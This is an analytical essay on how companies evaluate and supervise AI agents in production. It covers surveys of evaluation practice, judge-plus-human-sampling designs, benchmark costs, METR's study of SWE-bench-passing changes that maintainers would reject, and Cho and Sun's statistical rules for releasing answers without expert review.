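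Pan and colleagues often describe the 52% as users of LLM-as-a-judge, meaning that a language model scores another model's output. But the group would also include a team whose software asks a model each question five times and keeps the most common answer.

Twelve respondents used both human checking and model-based methods, 11 used human checking but not models, and four used models but not human checking. If the two approaches were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 11 to four would still occur about 12% of the time, so these answers are weak evidence that human checking is more common. The difference was smaller in LangChain's survey of late 2025, where 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used a model as judge.

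Only 12 of the 31 teams had compared their agent with a way of doing the job without one. Eight said that no alternative existed, and 11 said that one might exist but they had not made a formal comparison. An insurer in that last group could not say whether its agent makes more mistakes than its nurses did.

In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with known correct answers. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions of a system to different users and compare the results. One company used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent by hand for each client. All of these methods need real users, so a team learns how good its agent is only after releasing it, which is a reason to limit the agent at first, whatever its true quality.

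### A judge, a threshold and a 5% sample

Seven of the 20 teams use a judge while the agent is running, and all seven combine it with human review in much the same way. Suppose a company's agent answers 1,000 questions a day from employees about pay and leave.

1. The agent writes an answer, and the judge, another call to a language model, scores how confident it is that the answer is right.
2. Software compares the score with a threshold that the team has set. Say 800 answers score above it and go straight to the employees.
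3. The other 200 wait for an expert in the personnel department, who approves or corrects them.
4. Experts also read a fixed share of the answers that passed. At 5%, that is 40 a day.
5. The developers use the experts' corrections to change the agent's instructions.

People read 240 of the 1,000 answers, and the other 760 go out on the judge's score alone. If 4% of the answers that passed are wrong, that is 32 a day. The daily sample will find one or two of them, which the employees have already read. Step 3 is human approval, while step 4 only measures how many bad answers pass the judge.

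Estimating an error rate of 4% to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 sampled answers, which is more than seven weeks of work at 40 answers a day. But if a new model suddenly doubled the error rate, the team would probably notice within a week or two, because the sample would contain about three errors a day instead of one or two.

The threshold matters most because it determines how many answers people read. A team without graded answers has little basis for setting it. The team can choose a high threshold and pay experts to read many good answers, or choose a low one and risk leaving bad answers unread.

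### Forty scenarios in several months

One team told Pan and colleagues that it spent months creating about 40 test scenarios, each with an environment, a problem and a solution. Reaching roughly 100 took another six months.

Even 100 scenarios provide little evidence about rare errors. If an agent passes all 40, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If it passes all 100, the rate could be 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a failure, and at ten new scenarios a month the team would need 20 more months to write the remaining 200. But the team could rerun them after each model upgrade, while it can't reuse a reviewer's approval of past cases.

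Building a benchmark takes a lot of work, partly because regulated fields such as insurance underwriting have little public data, so teams write cases from scratch with experts. A company that builds voice agents found its core features easy to test, but most of its engineering goes into each client's own tools, products and local dialogue, and it can't write a benchmark for every client. Four of the five teams that had benchmarks saved effort by using material they already had, such as system logs, pull requests and support tickets.

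Three teams struggled to fit their agents into the automated testing that software companies run after each code change. These tests usually require the same output every time. An agent may tell an employee that she has 12 days of leave left and phrase the same fact differently on the next run, so an exact comparison fails although both answers are right. An agent may also pass a test one day and fail it the next with no change to the code. The teams had tests from the systems their agents were replacing, but found no effective way to adapt them. A judge model could compare meanings instead of words, but its mistakes would then affect the test results.

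Insurers learn late whether an agent's decisions were right, so they could test it on past cases whose outcomes they already know. But past cases won't include the new treatments and new policy wording on which the agent is most likely to fail.

Teams that find errors may also not know how to fix them. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, not all of them agents, between February and May 2025. Many had evaluation data but could not use it to improve their products, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. For example, if a chatbot gives the wrong leave allowance, its score falls whether the search returned last year's policy or the model misread this year's.

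When an agent's work is hard to test, teams have a reason to fix the order of its steps as well as review its output, because a fixed order lets them test each step separately. Easier testing may be part of what the interviewed teams mean when they say they use structured workflows for control.

### Most teams record, fewer grade

Software for recording what an agent does is already widespread. LangChain asked its 1,340 respondents about observability (recording an agent's steps and tool calls so that people can inspect them), offline evaluation (running the agent on a test set), and online evaluation (scoring the agent's work for real users).

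| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | not given |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

LangChain's commercial interest and volunteer sample may inflate all the figures, but they don't obviously explain why recording is so much more common than evaluation. A more likely reason is that the same recording software works for any agent, while grading requires someone to decide what counts as a right answer for each job. If so, the teams lack graded examples more than they lack tools.

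In LangChain's survey, nearly a quarter of respondents with agents in production do no evaluation, so a lack of testing did not stop them from releasing an agent. They may have limited its autonomy because they couldn't test it, or they may not have been worried about releasing it untested. The survey results don't distinguish these explanations, because LangChain does not report how limits vary with evaluation.

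### Do cheap checks loosen the limits?

Coding agents have far more freedom than the insurance agent in the interviews, and software can easily check their work. This fits the idea that agents are limited because their work is hard to test. But coding mistakes that a test catches also do less harm, and models may be better at code, so either could explain the difference.

Two agents in the interviews allow a slightly closer comparison. Both work in a sandbox and have compilers and test suites to check their work. The one that migrates code is the only agent that explores without constraints, while the one that speeds up database queries does not. Easy checks may be necessary for that much freedom, but they were not sufficient for the database agent.

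Pan and colleagues also list seven teams that rely on expert review while they build test sets, because their current tests don't cover enough. This is the most direct evidence for the testing explanation. The list includes the insurance and personnel teams, as expected, and also the code-migration team. That team's automated checks let the agent explore freely, but evidently didn't cover everything the team wanted to know about the result.

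The n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues studied are evidence against this explanation. The model's most common job in them is writing text, which software can't easily judge, so if the explanation were right, we would expect people to check it. Yet few of the workflows include a detectable approval step. Although published templates are not deployments, they suggest that people will leave hard-to-check work unchecked when a mistake would do little harm.

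### Passing the tests and failing the review

Automated tests for code cover less than reviewers care about, even though coding is supposed to be easy to check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides evidence from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a fix as correct if the code passes a set of automated tests. METR examined whether the people who run those projects would accept the same fixes.

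Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. To see how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

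After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

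METR made the review more lenient by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, but the setting was stricter than normal in other ways. The agents had a single attempt, whereas a developer would normally revise the work after comments, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The models are also more than a year old. The study doesn't show that the gap between benchmark scores and acceptance is widening. Scores rose faster than acceptance did, but the difference falls within the margin of error when METR counts only models that were the best of their time.

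These results help explain where coding agents are limited. Automated tests catch many errors along the way, so an agent can work for a long time without interruption. But passing the tests isn't enough to justify adding a change to the project, so a person still reviews it at the end.

Human review is also an imperfect standard. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted. Some of those rejections may reflect higher standards today, but many probably reflect taste. Disagreement among reviewers limits how closely an automated check can match their decisions.

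### Buying automation with expert judgements

In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) worked out how many human judgements a company would need before it could safely stop reading some of its agent's answers. They did this for a system much like the judge-and-sample design.

The test case uses questions about companies' financial reports, such as how fast one division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked. A small OpenAI model writes an answer, a stronger one scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback, and the small model tries again, for up to ten rounds. Answers were right 53.6% of the time after one round and 88.7% after ten. The imagined company accepts errors in at most 5% of the answers it releases unread, so it can't release every answer unread.

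A release rule sets the score an answer must reach (0.90, 0.95 or 1.00) and the number of attempts allowed (one to ten). The method chooses among the 30 possible combinations.

For each trial question, the method picks one of the three scores at random and runs the system until an answer reaches that score. An expert marks the answer right or wrong. Once the experts have marked a set number of answers, the method counts, for each rule, how many of them the rule would have released (*R*) and how many of those were wrong (*B*). It then calculates the probability of *B* or fewer errors if the rule's true error rate were exactly 5%, P(Bin(*R*, 0.05) ≤ *B*). The rule passes if this probability is small enough. With 30 rules, a bad one could pass by luck, so the method requires a smaller probability than it would for a single rule, which keeps the chance of approving any bad rule below 10%. For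 example, a rule that allows all ten attempts passes if the experts find no errors in 88 answers or one error in 128. The company adopts whichever passing rule releases the most answers. If none passes, experts handle every question.

Cho and Sun repeated this 30 times for each number of expert judgements and tried the chosen rules on 1,000 fresh questions.

| Expert judgements | Average share of questions released without review |
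|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 2,000 | 11.5% |
| 3,000 | 17.5% |
| 5,000 | 24.2% |

About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, whatever the number of judgements. Each repetition was closer to all or nothing, although the averages make it look as if the company gradually hands over more work. With 1,000 judgements, the method approved no rule in 27 of the 30 repetitions, and in the other three it approved one that released 25% of the questions. With 5,000, it approved that same rule in 29 repetitions. The system was equally good throughout. The additional judgements changed only whether the company could show that it was good, which is the situation the testing explanation describes.

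Cho and Sun also tried releasing an answer whenever the judge's score stayed high for three or five rounds in a row. With a threshold of 0.90 or 0.95, this released 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the answers were wrong. Requiring a perfect score in every round kept errors within the limit but released at most 1.3% of the questions. The best rule was to release an answer after a single perfect score within ten attempts. A team could have guessed this rule, which uses only the judge's score, but would not have known it was safe without the experts.

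The number of judgements needed varies, and the company needed five thousand largely because it did not know in advance which rule to test. Answers reach scores of 0.90 or 0.95 far more often than 1.00, so only about an eighth of the judgements concerned the strictest score, which the method ended up approving. If the company had tested only that score from the start, and the true error rate was 1.2%, the same formulas imply that 200 judgements would have been enough about nine times in ten.

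The number of judgements needed also depends on how far the system's error rate is below the company's tolerance. Cho and Sun prove that this number grows in proportion to 1/Δ², where Δ is that margin, so halving the margin quadruples the judgements needed. In a simulation with a 10% tolerance, a system with a margin of five percentage points needed 600 judgements to reach its automation target reliably, and one with a margin of one point needed 16,300. When they repeated the experiment on 1,676 harder financial questions, the best rule had an error rate of about 1.5%, but with a 5% tolerance and 800 judgements the method never approved it. With a 10% tolerance, the method approved the rule in 22 of 30 repetitions and released 10.6% of the questions on average.

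Better models therefore make testing cheaper as well as reducing errors. But Cho and Sun also prove that some expert judgements remain necessary however many times the company runs the system. Two systems could give the same answers with the same scores but differ in how often an expert would call those answers right, because the experts' standards differ, and only expert judgements can reveal that difference.

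The experiment is simpler than most real deployments. The models used no tools, and no experts took part. The marks came from the benchmark's grading program, which the researchers corrected and checked against the financial reports. They left out 377 questions whose answers they could not settle, but a company's staff would have to deal with such questions. The method also assumes that every mark is correct. This would be a serious problem for code if experienced maintainers reject a third of acceptable changes, because nobody can establish a 5% error rate with marks that unreliable.

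The guarantee also holds only while the system and the kind of question stay the same, so a company that changes its model has to collect new judgements. Companies change models often. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses records from customers of its monitoring software, found that more than 70% of organisations use three or more models. If experts mark 5,000 answers and the rule then releases a quarter of answers without review, the company must process 20,000 questions before the rule has saved the experts as much marking as they did to set it up. If the company replaces the model before then, it would have been less work for the experts to read every answer.

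### Would better tools remove the people?

Whether agents are limited because their work is hard to test depends partly on what people contribute when they check it. Someone has to decide what counts as good work, but tools can do much of the checking of each output against that standard. In the financial experiment, a few hundred or a few thousand judgements let the answers to a quarter of later questions go out without anyone reading them.

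Deciding what counts as good is harder to hand over. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal human judgement, which practitioners call a "vibe check", is a necessary adaptation to language models rather than a stopgap until better metrics exist. They cite Google's NotebookLM team, which wanted to know whether the podcasts its product makes from documents were entertaining. Neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales worked, because humour depends so much on context.

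The interviews are limited evidence that this is necessary. Van der Maden and colleagues deliberately chose people without dedicated evaluation staff or software, who may rely on informal checks because they lack the resources for anything else. They also describe teams moving from informal checks towards systematic ones. But larger companies rely on people too. They cite a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which 76.6% of testing effort was manual. The evidence better supports a weaker claim: people are still needed to set the standard, and how often they must apply it themselves depends on the job.

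Some jobs could be tested with almost no examples marked by experts. For instance, software can check whether the columns of an invoice add up. Cho and Sun's minimum does not apply there, because it assumes that only experts can see whether an answer is right. But the maintainers' reviews show that few jobs are like this, since even in code the tests cover only some of what people want. A judge model that knew a project's standards might catch more of the faults, but maintainers would first have to mark a set of changes to check that the judge was reliable.

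Pan and colleagues expect that human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, partly because experts know things about the work that the system does not. Where mistakes must be very rare, the number of cases needed for testing is another reason to keep people involved. To show at 95% confidence that an agent errs in fewer than one case in 10,000, experts must check about 30,000 cases without finding an error. An insurer that handles 10,000 requests a year would need three years to collect that many, and its nurses would have to read every request during that time.
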